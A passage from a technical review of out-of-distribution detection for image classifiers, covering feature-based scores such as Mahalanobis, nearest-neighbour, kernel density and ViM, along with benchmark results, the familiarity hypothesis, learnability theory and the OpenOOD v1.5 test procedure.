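S_Maha = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of the training features of class c. The covariance matrix Σ measures how the features vary, individually and together, around their class means. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where the features vary a lot and more weight in directions where they hardly vary. The score is meant to catch inputs whose features lie far from every class, even if the final layer assigns them a label with high confidence.

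Suppose an encoder produces only two features, and four training pictures of cats have the features (−2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their mean is (0, 0). The variance is 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and the two don't vary together, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is

a²/4 + b²/0.25

The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 9/4 = 2.25 for a new input at (3, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for one at (0, 2). The second input scores as more novel, even though its straight-line distance from the mean is 2 rather than 3, because cats vary little in that direction.

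The formula assumes that each class forms a single elliptical Gaussian cloud, densest at its center, and that all classes have the same shape. The four cats break the first assumption because they form two separate pairs, perhaps indoor and outdoor pictures, with nothing in between. An input at (0, 0) falls in the gap but gets a distance of 0, the best possible score.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to real features and found that they did not. Such a test can detect deviations too small to affect a detector, so the score's performance is better evidence of whether the deviations matter. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.842 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes but 0.587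 with CIFAR-100. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell much less, from 0.880 to 0.803.

A variant, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. This discounts directions in which an input is unusual for the whole dataset, not just for its class. The variant scored 0.898 and 0.802 in the same comparison, so the original score's weakness on CIFAR-100 came in large part from how it weighted the directions.

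Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet models. Most feature directions don't help separate a given unseen class from the known ones, but the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required images of the unseen classes, and the directions that worked best for one test set made detection worse on others.

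### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun and colleagues avoid assuming a shape by comparing the new input with individual training examples. They divide every feature vector by its length, measure the distance from the new input to all the stored training features, and take the k-th smallest:

S_kNN = −‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th nearest training example. Setting k above 1 keeps one stray training example from making an unusual input look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

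The squared distance between two vectors u and v of length one is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). The k-th nearest training example is therefore also the k-th most similar by cosine, so a detector can use either measure.

Dividing each feature vector by its length can greatly improve detection. Features of known classes tend to be longer than those of unseen ones, so without normalisation two known inputs can be far apart just because their vectors are long. On a contrastively trained ImageNet network, normalising the features lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

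### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation also uses the stored training features, but adds up a contribution from each of them that fades with distance:

S_kde = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / 2h²)

The sum runs over the n training features z_i, and the bandwidth h sets how far each one's influence reaches. The formula omits a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. The score is high where training examples are dense. The table applies all three feature scores to the cat example, keeping the features at their original length so that the distances are easy to check.

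| New input | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd nearest example | Kernel density, h = 1 | Kernel density, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), just beyond one pair | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| (0, 0), in the gap | 0 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| (0, 2), above the gap | 16 | 2.50 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The nearest-neighbour score and the kernel density with h = 1 both rank the input next to a pair of cats as the most familiar. With h = 3, the kernels are so wide that the two pairs merge into one cluster, and the input in the gap ranks as the most familiar, as it does with the Mahalanobis distance. Kernel density doesn't assume a shape for the classes, but it assumes that one bandwidth suits the whole feature space. The nearest-neighbour method has no bandwidth to set, since it widens its search until it finds k examples.

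The distance to the k-th neighbour is itself a rough density estimate. If it is small, k examples fit into a small region, so the density there is high. For unit-length vectors with m features, Sun and colleagues use

density ≈ k / (n c r^(m−1))

where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. They proved that thresholding r gives the same decisions as an ideal classifier based on this estimate, provided that unseen inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. Unseen classes that resemble known ones don't satisfy that condition, because their features cluster close to the dense regions or inside them.

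In tests on networks trained with standard cross-entropy, the nearest-neighbour score had a lower (better) average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score, at 29.2% against 37.9% for CIFAR-10 and 54.7% against 87.4% for ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, however, the Mahalanobis score did better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), though much worse on pictures of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet, the energy score had a slightly higher average FPR95 than nearest neighbours, at 58.4%, but a better AUROC, at 0.862 against 0.844. Nearest neighbours did far better than energy on textures and worse on scenes.

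### Combining features and logits

The final layer discards information. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Feature scores can use these changes, but a score that leaves out the logits also leaves out information about how well the input matches each class.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the two by adding an artificial class for unfamiliar inputs and computing that class's "virtual logit" from the features.

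1. Find the principal space, which consists of the D directions in which the training features extend furthest. (The origin is first shifted so that the final layer needs no constants b_k.) The part of a feature vector that lies outside this space is its residual, r.
2. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get the virtual logit, α‖r‖. The constant is the average maximum logit divided by the average residual length, both over training images, so the virtual logit is typically about as large as the top ordinary one.
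3. Add the virtual logit to the ordinary logits and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class indicates how unfamiliar the input is.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 6 and the average residual length is 1.5, so α = 6/1.5 = 4. Two inputs both have logits 4, 1 and 0, but their residuals have lengths 1 and 2. Multiplying these lengths by α gives virtual logits of 4 and 8, and the virtual class probabilities are then 0.48 and 0.98. Any score computed from the original logits alone is the same for both inputs, but ViM gives the second a much higher novelty score.

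Ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order, reversed, as the score

S_ViM = ln Σ_k exp(f_k) − α‖r‖

ViM is thus the energy score minus a penalty for features outside the principal space. It assumes that features of known classes lie close to a flat, lower-dimensional part of the feature space, but makes no assumption about how they are distributed within it. Researchers must choose how many dimensions the principal space has. *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues in using 1,000 dimensions for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048, and half the number of features for smaller networks.

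With a BiT network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 across four test sets, compared with 0.866 for the best alternative. The residual alone detected textures well but did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where detection depends on subtle differences between similar classes.

### What each score needs

All these detectors need some known-class inputs to set the threshold. Beyond that, their requirements differ considerably.

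| Score | What the detector stores | Training labels needed for the score | What it assumes about known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Nothing | No | One class is clearly ahead |
| Maximum logit | Nothing | No | At least one logit is high |
| Energy | Nothing | No | The logits are high overall |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and a covariance matrix | Yes | Each class is one Gaussian cloud, and all have the same shape |
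| k-th nearest neighbour | Training features, or a sample of them | No | Classes are about equally dense |
| Kernel density | Training features and a bandwidth | No | One bandwidth suits all classes |
| ViM | Principal directions and α | No | Features lie near a flat subspace |

The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it applies the same threshold to every class. If the features of one class are more spread out than those of the others, the detector will reject more members of that class.

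The main drawback of nearest neighbours is storage. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing 2,048 features for each at four bytes per number takes about 10 gigabytes. The class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training features worked just as well, with an FPR95 of 54.3% against 54.7% for the full set. Using the smaller set also reduced the time per image from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis score took 35.8 milliseconds.

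### Which scores lead, and on which models

Recent comparisons have not found a single best score. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. The eight test sets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. It rescales each input's features before computing the energy score, and it is the detector with input-dependent scaling mentioned in the previous section. Four others were also near the top:

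- NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to the nearest training examples
- ASH, which removes weak activations and rescales the rest before computing energy
- fDBD, which uses the distance from the features to the decision boundaries
- GRAM, which compares patterns of activation throughout the network with those seen in training

Softmax confidence was among the lower-ranked of the 21 methods compared. None of them was a plain kernel density estimate, so the comparison gives little evidence of how that score would rank.

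These average ranks poorly predict how detectors will rank on any particular network. In a statistical breakdown of the AUROC results, the choice of detector by itself accounted for 7% of the variation, the choice of network for 10%, and the interaction between them for 21%, meaning that different detectors suit different networks. Only the type of unseen input accounted for more, at 34%.

Part of the reason is that modern training methods change the features and logits that the scores rely on. MixUp trains on blends of two images, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and the TorchVision 2 recipe uses both along with other techniques. All three raise accuracy. The table shows how maximum logit and ReAct performed with these methods when the unseen images came from iNaturalist. ReAct caps unusually strong activations before computing energy.

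| Training method | Accuracy on known classes | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct did much better than the other detector on the original network but worse on the most accurate one. Krumpl and colleagues found that these training methods compress the features and make the maximum logits of known and unseen images overlap more. Many detectors did best, or close to it, on the original network, which suggests that their designers tuned them to it. GRAM and fDBD were more stable, with AUROCs averaging only about 2 percentage points below their results on the original network.

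The scores also differ in how well they separate misclassified images of known classes from images of unseen classes. Across the 56 networks, softmax confidence separated correctly classified images from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but misclassified images from unseen ones with only 0.677. The nearest-neighbour figures were 0.891 and 0.840, and GRAM scored 0.897 on both. Softmax confidence tends to reject difficult pictures of known classes along with the unseen ones. This is a drawback for finding new classes but useful for catching any wrong answer, since softmax confidence was also the best of the three at picking out misclassified images.

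The ranking of scores also changes with the architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unseen classes were similar to the known ones, while NNGuide and fDBD became more competitive as the difference grew. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the space the training data occupies, as ViM's residual does. Krumpl and colleagues tested four transformers and found that distance-based scores still performed fairly well, while methods that reshape activations did much worse.

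Even scores computed from the same logits can rank differently from one setting to another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests networks that learn the 200 bird species in the CUB-200 dataset in stages. With 5 stages, the AUROC was 0.842 for maximum logit, 0.838 for energy and 0.793 for softmax confidence. With 20 stages, softmax confidence ranked first at 0.796, ahead of maximum logit at 0.781 and energy at 0.734. Softmax confidence hardly changed, while the two scores that use the level of the logits became much worse.

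Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the geometry of a network's training features to predict which scores would suit it. They measured how tightly each class clusters around its mean, how evenly the class means are spread, and how closely the means line up with the weight vectors of the final layer. When the classes were tightly clustered and well aligned, scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries tended to do better. They then fitted a predictor to one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and used it to shortlist scores for another, ResNet-18, without any unseen-class images for ResNet-18. The shortlist closed 55 to 80% of the gap between always using the best single score and making the best possible choice. To get that result, the user must pick the best score from the shortlist, which in practice still requires some test images from unseen classes.

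Krumpl and colleagues consider the top methods on established benchmarks generally reliable for networks with standard training. For networks with heavier regularisation, such as MixUp or CutMix, they recommend nearest neighbours, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis, or else a test on the network itself. This advice covers which score works best in practice, but doesn't address Li and colleagues' objection that all of these scores measure something other than whether an input belongs to a new class.

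## Why an unseen class can have the features of a known one

All the scores in the previous section use features that a network learned to separate its known classes. Li and colleagues argue that no such score measures whether an input belongs to a new class, which is what a detector is meant to determine. A feature score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and a logit score measures how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. Either can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the class is new, and Li and colleagues see no easy fix.

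The cross-entropy loss falls when the network learns features that separate the known classes. When cats, airplanes and trucks are known but dogs are not, a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs lowers the loss only if it also helps to distinguish cats from airplanes or trucks. Fur and ears already do that well, so the encoder may never learn how a dog's muzzle differs from a cat's. Dogs and cats can then end up with the same features, and no score computed from those features can separate them.

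Usually the overlap is only partial, and then there is a best possible score. Suppose the features of all pictures fall into three regions, in these shares:

| Region of feature space | Cats (known) | Dogs (unseen) | Foxes (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The best score that can be computed from these regions ranks them by the share of known pictures divided by the share of unseen ones. For dogs the ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6, which gives the order A, B, C and an AUROC of 0.825, counting ties as half. For foxes the ratios are 6, 0.375 and 1, so the best order is A, C, B, with an AUROC of 0.775. A detector that kept the order for dogs would reach only 0.725 on foxes. The overlap of the features limits the AUROC a detector can reach, and a detector can fall short of that limit because it doesn't know which unseen class to expect.

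### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues tested the argument on the network for airplanes, cats and trucks from the start of this report. The network, a ResNet-18, labelled 95% of pictures from its known classes correctly. When they plotted the features along the two directions of greatest variation, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

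The result doesn't prove that the network learned nothing about dogs, because a plot of two directions can hide differences in the others, and the Mahalanobis distance is only one score. A network also needs few features to tell three very different classes apart, so this is a favourable case for the argument.

In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, to tell automobiles from trucks. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence was distributed almost identically for dogs and real trucks. Overlap can therefore occur even between classes that look nothing alike to a person, because it depends on which features happened to separate the known classes.

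### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues measured the ceiling in larger networks by training what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate known from unseen inputs using labelled features of both, which no real detector has. They tested it on held-out features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The unseen images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

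They then divided the error of the Mahalanobis score into three parts:

1 − A_Maha = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_Maha) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

Each A is an AUROC. A_selected is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score when it uses only the feature directions that work best for the given unseen images. If A_Maha were 0.70, A_selected 0.82 and A_oracle 0.90, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.08 from other causes.

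On ImageNet-OOD even the oracle made clear errors. For the two transformers, selecting the right directions removed nearly all the error that was not due to indistinguishable features. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which use only known-class data, were little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance for the transformers.

Li and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they call the oracle's error irreducible. The oracle draws a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. The limit also applies only to the final features. A detector such as GRAM, which uses activations from throughout the network, could still find differences that the last layers discard.

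The gap between oracles and detectors also appears with data other than photographs. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained linear oracles on measurements of how a network's features change when some of its components are switched off. Across 19 settings, the oracles' AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. For a document classifier trained without résumés, the oracle reached 0.992 and three detectors scored between 0.880 and 0.888. For a text classifier trained without posts about Macintosh hardware, the oracle reached 0.882, while every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The text classifier retained much of the information needed to recognise the new topic, but the detectors could not find it without examples.

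Balachandran regards Li and colleagues' result as an example of the same gap, but also shows that a detector can fail badly for a simpler reason. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than chance. The supposedly unseen memos belonged to a class in the training data, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

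### Uncertainty about the label

Besides the problem of overlapping features, logit scores have one of their own, because a picture can be hard to label without being new. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but each has only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such images. Networks' predictions were much less confident for these images than for other known-class images, and logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

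The opposite error occurs when a network is sure about an unseen class. Networks trained on ImageNet often label images from the "striped" class of Textures with high confidence, and logit scores performed close to chance on that class. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

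Li and colleagues found even higher error rates on a language task. They used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences came from image captions instead of the original mix of sources, the FPR95 was at least 95% for all four logit scores. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting the new sentences may be correct. The result is therefore not evidence against using logit scores to detect unseen classes.

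### Training on examples of the unknown

One obvious repair is to show the network what it should reject. Outlier exposure works like the noise training described earlier, but pushes the probabilities towards an even split for images from outside the known classes instead of noise. The loss becomes

L = L_known + α L_outlier, where L_outlier = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k

L_known is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the known classes, and L_outlier is averaged over the outlier images. For a three-class network, L_outlier is lowest, at 1.10, when each probability is 1/3. An outlier image of a dog with logits 4, 1 and 0 has a loss of 2.40, so training would push those logits closer together.

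Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, using a separate set of photographs as outliers. Compared with standard training, this improved detection on most of the six unseen test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. It also lowered accuracy on the known classes, and by more than 10% when the images' appearance changed, for example through noise, blur or fog, even though their correct labels stayed the same. Training a network to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of images can therefore make it worse at recognizing the classes it was built to recognize.

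Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers for the extra class, then tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class. It failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They concluded that the extra class works only if its training examples resemble the inputs the network later receives.

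However, two classes are a very small sample of "anything else". Rashid and colleagues trained an ordinary extra class on a much broader collection, and it worked well on realistic test sets, although those sets may have resembled the training images. Li and colleagues' objection is strongest where new objects keep changing, as in their example of autonomous driving.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

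A different approach is to ask whether several plausible networks agree. An ensemble consists of networks trained separately on the same data, and Bayesian methods similarly consider many possible settings of a network's weights. Their combined uncertainty has two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I

H is the entropy. The first term on the right is high when each network's own prediction is uncertain. The second, I, measures how much the networks' predictions disagree, and is known as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network gives "cat" and "truck" the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 comes from disagreement. If both networks gave an even split, the total would again be 0.69, but none of it would come from disagreement.

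Networks are expected to agree on known classes and disagree on new ones. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement is still about which known label fits, and that it shrinks as training data accumulates. With unlimited data, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, although unseen classes would still exist. They tested this with features from an ImageNet network and a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection performance fell toward that of a single network.

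This experiment varied only the final layer. Networks with separately trained encoders can also learn different features, and one of them may separate a new class that the others miss. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) expect only modest gains from ensembles that share one set of features, and argue that an ensemble must learn different representations to improve detection substantially.

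### Larger models and models of the data

More training data and larger networks help. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Larger models tended to learn more of the features that separate known from unseen classes, but the improvement with size was slow. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest model. The best of six ordinary detectors still performed well below the oracle as the models grew.

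In a wider comparison of 54 models, some of the strongest did well because they had already learned about the classes treated as unseen in the test. They had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues still recommend broad pretraining, because a network that has learned to distinguish many things is more likely to have the features needed for a new one.

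They also examined generative models, which learn how common an input x is among the known data, p(x). An unlikely input seems a natural candidate for rejection. But by Bayes' rule the probability that x is unseen depends on a ratio:

p(unseen | x) ∝ p(x | unseen) / p(x)

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with known data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unseen data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by value, from low to high, gives 0.92 because the unseen data are shifted only to the right. A model centred far to the left of the known data would produce this second ranking, even though it fits the known data very poorly.

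Something similar happened with real features. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a Gaussian model of ImageNet features with a trivial one. This made the model less accurate, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, also failed badly at detecting Textures. It could often reconstruct those images accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

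They advise deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, another position paper, argues that detectors are better used to check a network while it runs than to find new classes.

### Detecting the absence of familiar features

If this argument were complete, detectors would fail much more often than they do. Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis to explain why detectors succeed. Under this hypothesis, as in Pearce and colleagues' account of the network as a filter, a detector based on logits works mainly because a new object lacks the features of the known classes. The detector doesn't need to represent anything about the new object.

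Suppose the features for fur, pointed ears, whiskers, a tail and paws each add 1 to the logit for "cat". A cat that shows all of them gets a logit of 5. A teapot shows none and gets 0, so it is easy to identify as unfamiliar from its maximum logit, even if the network has no feature for spouts or handles. A dog that shows all of them except whiskers gets 4, and a threshold low enough to accept cats seen from behind may accept the dog too.

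Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures of those classes had an average of about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for pictures of the other four classes.

To find out whether the missing features described the object or the background, they used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with each object outlined. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes, adding ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects, and held out seven others. They then blurred only the object in each known-class picture and recorded which features changed. If blurring lowers a feature's activation, that feature responds to the object. For each unseen picture, they compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for that logit's class.

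In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfall was 7.5. Features that normally respond to the object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of this, or 83%. Across all 857 unseen pictures, the same kind of feature explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score. Most new objects can be detected because these features contribute less than usual. In the unseen pictures that looked most familiar, however, they contributed more than in an average known picture, which made the new objects harder to detect.

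Later work found the same pattern in individual classes. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) identifies a set of core features for each ImageNet class. Plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist that a network had labelled "plant pot" partly activated the core features of plant pots, but hardly activated those of rosehips, an unrelated class. Models therefore tend to mistake unseen classes for very similar known ones with high confidence, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

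### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer tested their hypothesis with three predictions. The first was that maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each class's logit gives most weight to the features relevant to that class. It did so in all five of their tests:

| Known classes | Unseen classes | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
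| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| 6 from ImageNette | 4 from ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 easier classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 harder classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The size of the difference varies between networks, since the Mahalanobis score did much better on CIFAR-10 in the *RankOOD* results. The advantage of maximum logit is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, but also with Li and colleagues' explanation that irrelevant directions weaken the Mahalanobis distance.

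The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. On the PASCAL images, the AUROC fell from 0.671 for ordinary images to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred and the unseen ones were not.

The third was that training on additional labelled classes would improve detection by producing more specific features. With 10 known and 10 unseen classes from CIFAR-100, Dietterich and Guyer added the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes, each with its own label. The AUROC of maximum logit rose from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits of the 10 known classes. Unlike a single "anything else" class, separate labels also require the network to learn what distinguishes the auxiliary classes from one another. The test was favourable because CIFAR-100 contains groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree, so many of the unseen classes had close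 relatives among the auxiliary ones.

The hypothesis also implies some failures that better training may not prevent. If a picture contains a familiar object next to a new one, the familiar object can produce a high logit, causing the detector to miss the new one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that someone could easily hide a new object from the detector by altering the picture to raise one of the logits.

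The familiarity hypothesis and the argument of Li and colleagues both imply that a detector built on known-class features will miss an unseen class that shares enough of them. Dietterich and Guyer think richer features could improve such detectors, while Li and colleagues consider the approach misconceived.

### Does better classification bring better detection?

If detection depends on features of the known classes, a network that learns those features better should also be a better detector. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks with three methods on small datasets, holding out some classes each time, and found a linear correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unseen ones.

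Across a range of architectures trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.63 for unseen classes far from the known ones in ImageNet's category hierarchy and 0.88 for close ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

Vaze and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities slightly less extreme. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.577 to 0.827. Switching from softmax confidence to the maximum logit added only 0.003. Across six benchmarks, this simple detector did about as well as the best specialised methods, so some of those methods' reported progress may have come from better classifiers.

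Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so low confidence should indicate a new class. But calibration concerns only known classes, and the LogitNorm results showed that a badly calibrated network can be an excellent detector. The familiarity hypothesis is a more direct explanation. A network that separates similar known classes needs more specific features, and an unseen object is less likely to have all of them.

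Among modern networks, the relationship also disappears at higher accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 models and found that more accurate networks tended to be better detectors up to the original model's accuracy of 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. The decline was marked for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GRAM. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist deliberately altered images, so even the positive correlation at lower accuracy may partly reflect that training.

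Accuracy is therefore a useful guide when the model gains it by learning more about the known classes, but not when it comes from a training method that compresses the features, such as MixUp or CutMix.

### When detection can be learned

Experiments can't show whether some undiscovered method would solve the problem, so several researchers have approached it mathematically. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about the unseen data.

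Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated which assumptions would be enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more known-class examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its set of possible classifiers allows. It must do so for every combination of known and unseen data under consideration. For a classifier h, the error is

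R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the error on known inputs, R_out the error on unseen ones, and α the share of inputs that are unseen. The learner doesn't know α. Fang and colleagues proved that learning requires the following condition for every α below 1:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Strictly, each minimum is the limit of what the available classifiers can achieve. The condition means that the same detector can do as well as possible on both known and unseen inputs.

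Overlap violates this condition. Suppose 20% of cats and 20% of dogs have exactly the same features, and everything else is easy to separate. Accepting every input gives no error on cats, and rejecting every input gives none on dogs, so the right-hand side is zero. But a detector must either accept or reject inputs with the shared features. Accepting them gives an error of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − α). If one input in ten is a dog (α = 0.1), accepting is better, with an error of 0.02 against 0.18. If nine in ten are dogs, rejecting is better by the same margin. Training on cats alone can't show which case applies, however many pictures are used.

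Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unseen inputs never overlap, if the classifiers have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs. A finite sample leaves gaps, and an unseen class might occupy any of them. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including some cases with finitely many possible known distributions. They conclude that it is learnable for images that clearly differ from the known ones in both class and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

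Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more positive result by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples needed depend on the data, instead of requiring one number that works for every case. Even under this definition, detection isn't always learnable when known and unseen inputs never coincide, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if the two are always more than some known distance τ apart. If the known data also fit within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for each required accuracy.

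The method behind this result accepts an input only if no unseen class could contain it, given the training examples. With a gap of τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It never accepts an input from an unseen class, and it rejects fewer inputs from known classes as the training examples cover more of the known region.

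Whether such a gap exists depends on the space in which the detector measures distance. A photograph of a dog is never identical to one of a cat, so the two classes don't overlap as images. But an encoder trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks can give dogs and cats the same features, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to those features.

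## Testing detectors on novel concepts

No theory yet predicts which new classes an encoder will separate from the known ones, so researchers have to test detectors on examples. They treat some classes as known and others as unseen, then measure how well a detector tells the two groups apart. The result depends heavily on which unseen classes they choose.

### A standard test, step by step

Zhang and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it works like this:

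1. Train a network on the 50,000 training images of the ten known classes.
2. Split the 10,000 test images into 9,000 for the test itself and 1,000 for choosing the detector's settings.
3. Collect datasets of unseen classes and remove any images that show a known class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes.
4. Choose settings, such as the number of neighbours k, using the 1,000 known images and another 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test.
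5. Score every test image, compute the AUROC and FPR95 for each unseen dataset, and average them within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups.
6. Repeat with three separately trained networks and average the results.

The fourth step corrects the common fault of choosing settings on the test images. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for this because it makes a detector look better than it would in use, when nobody has examples of the new class. The first version of their own benchmark had a similar flaw. Some classes in the outlier images it supplied for training also appeared in the test, so a network could learn to recognise them.

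### From house numbers to ImageNet

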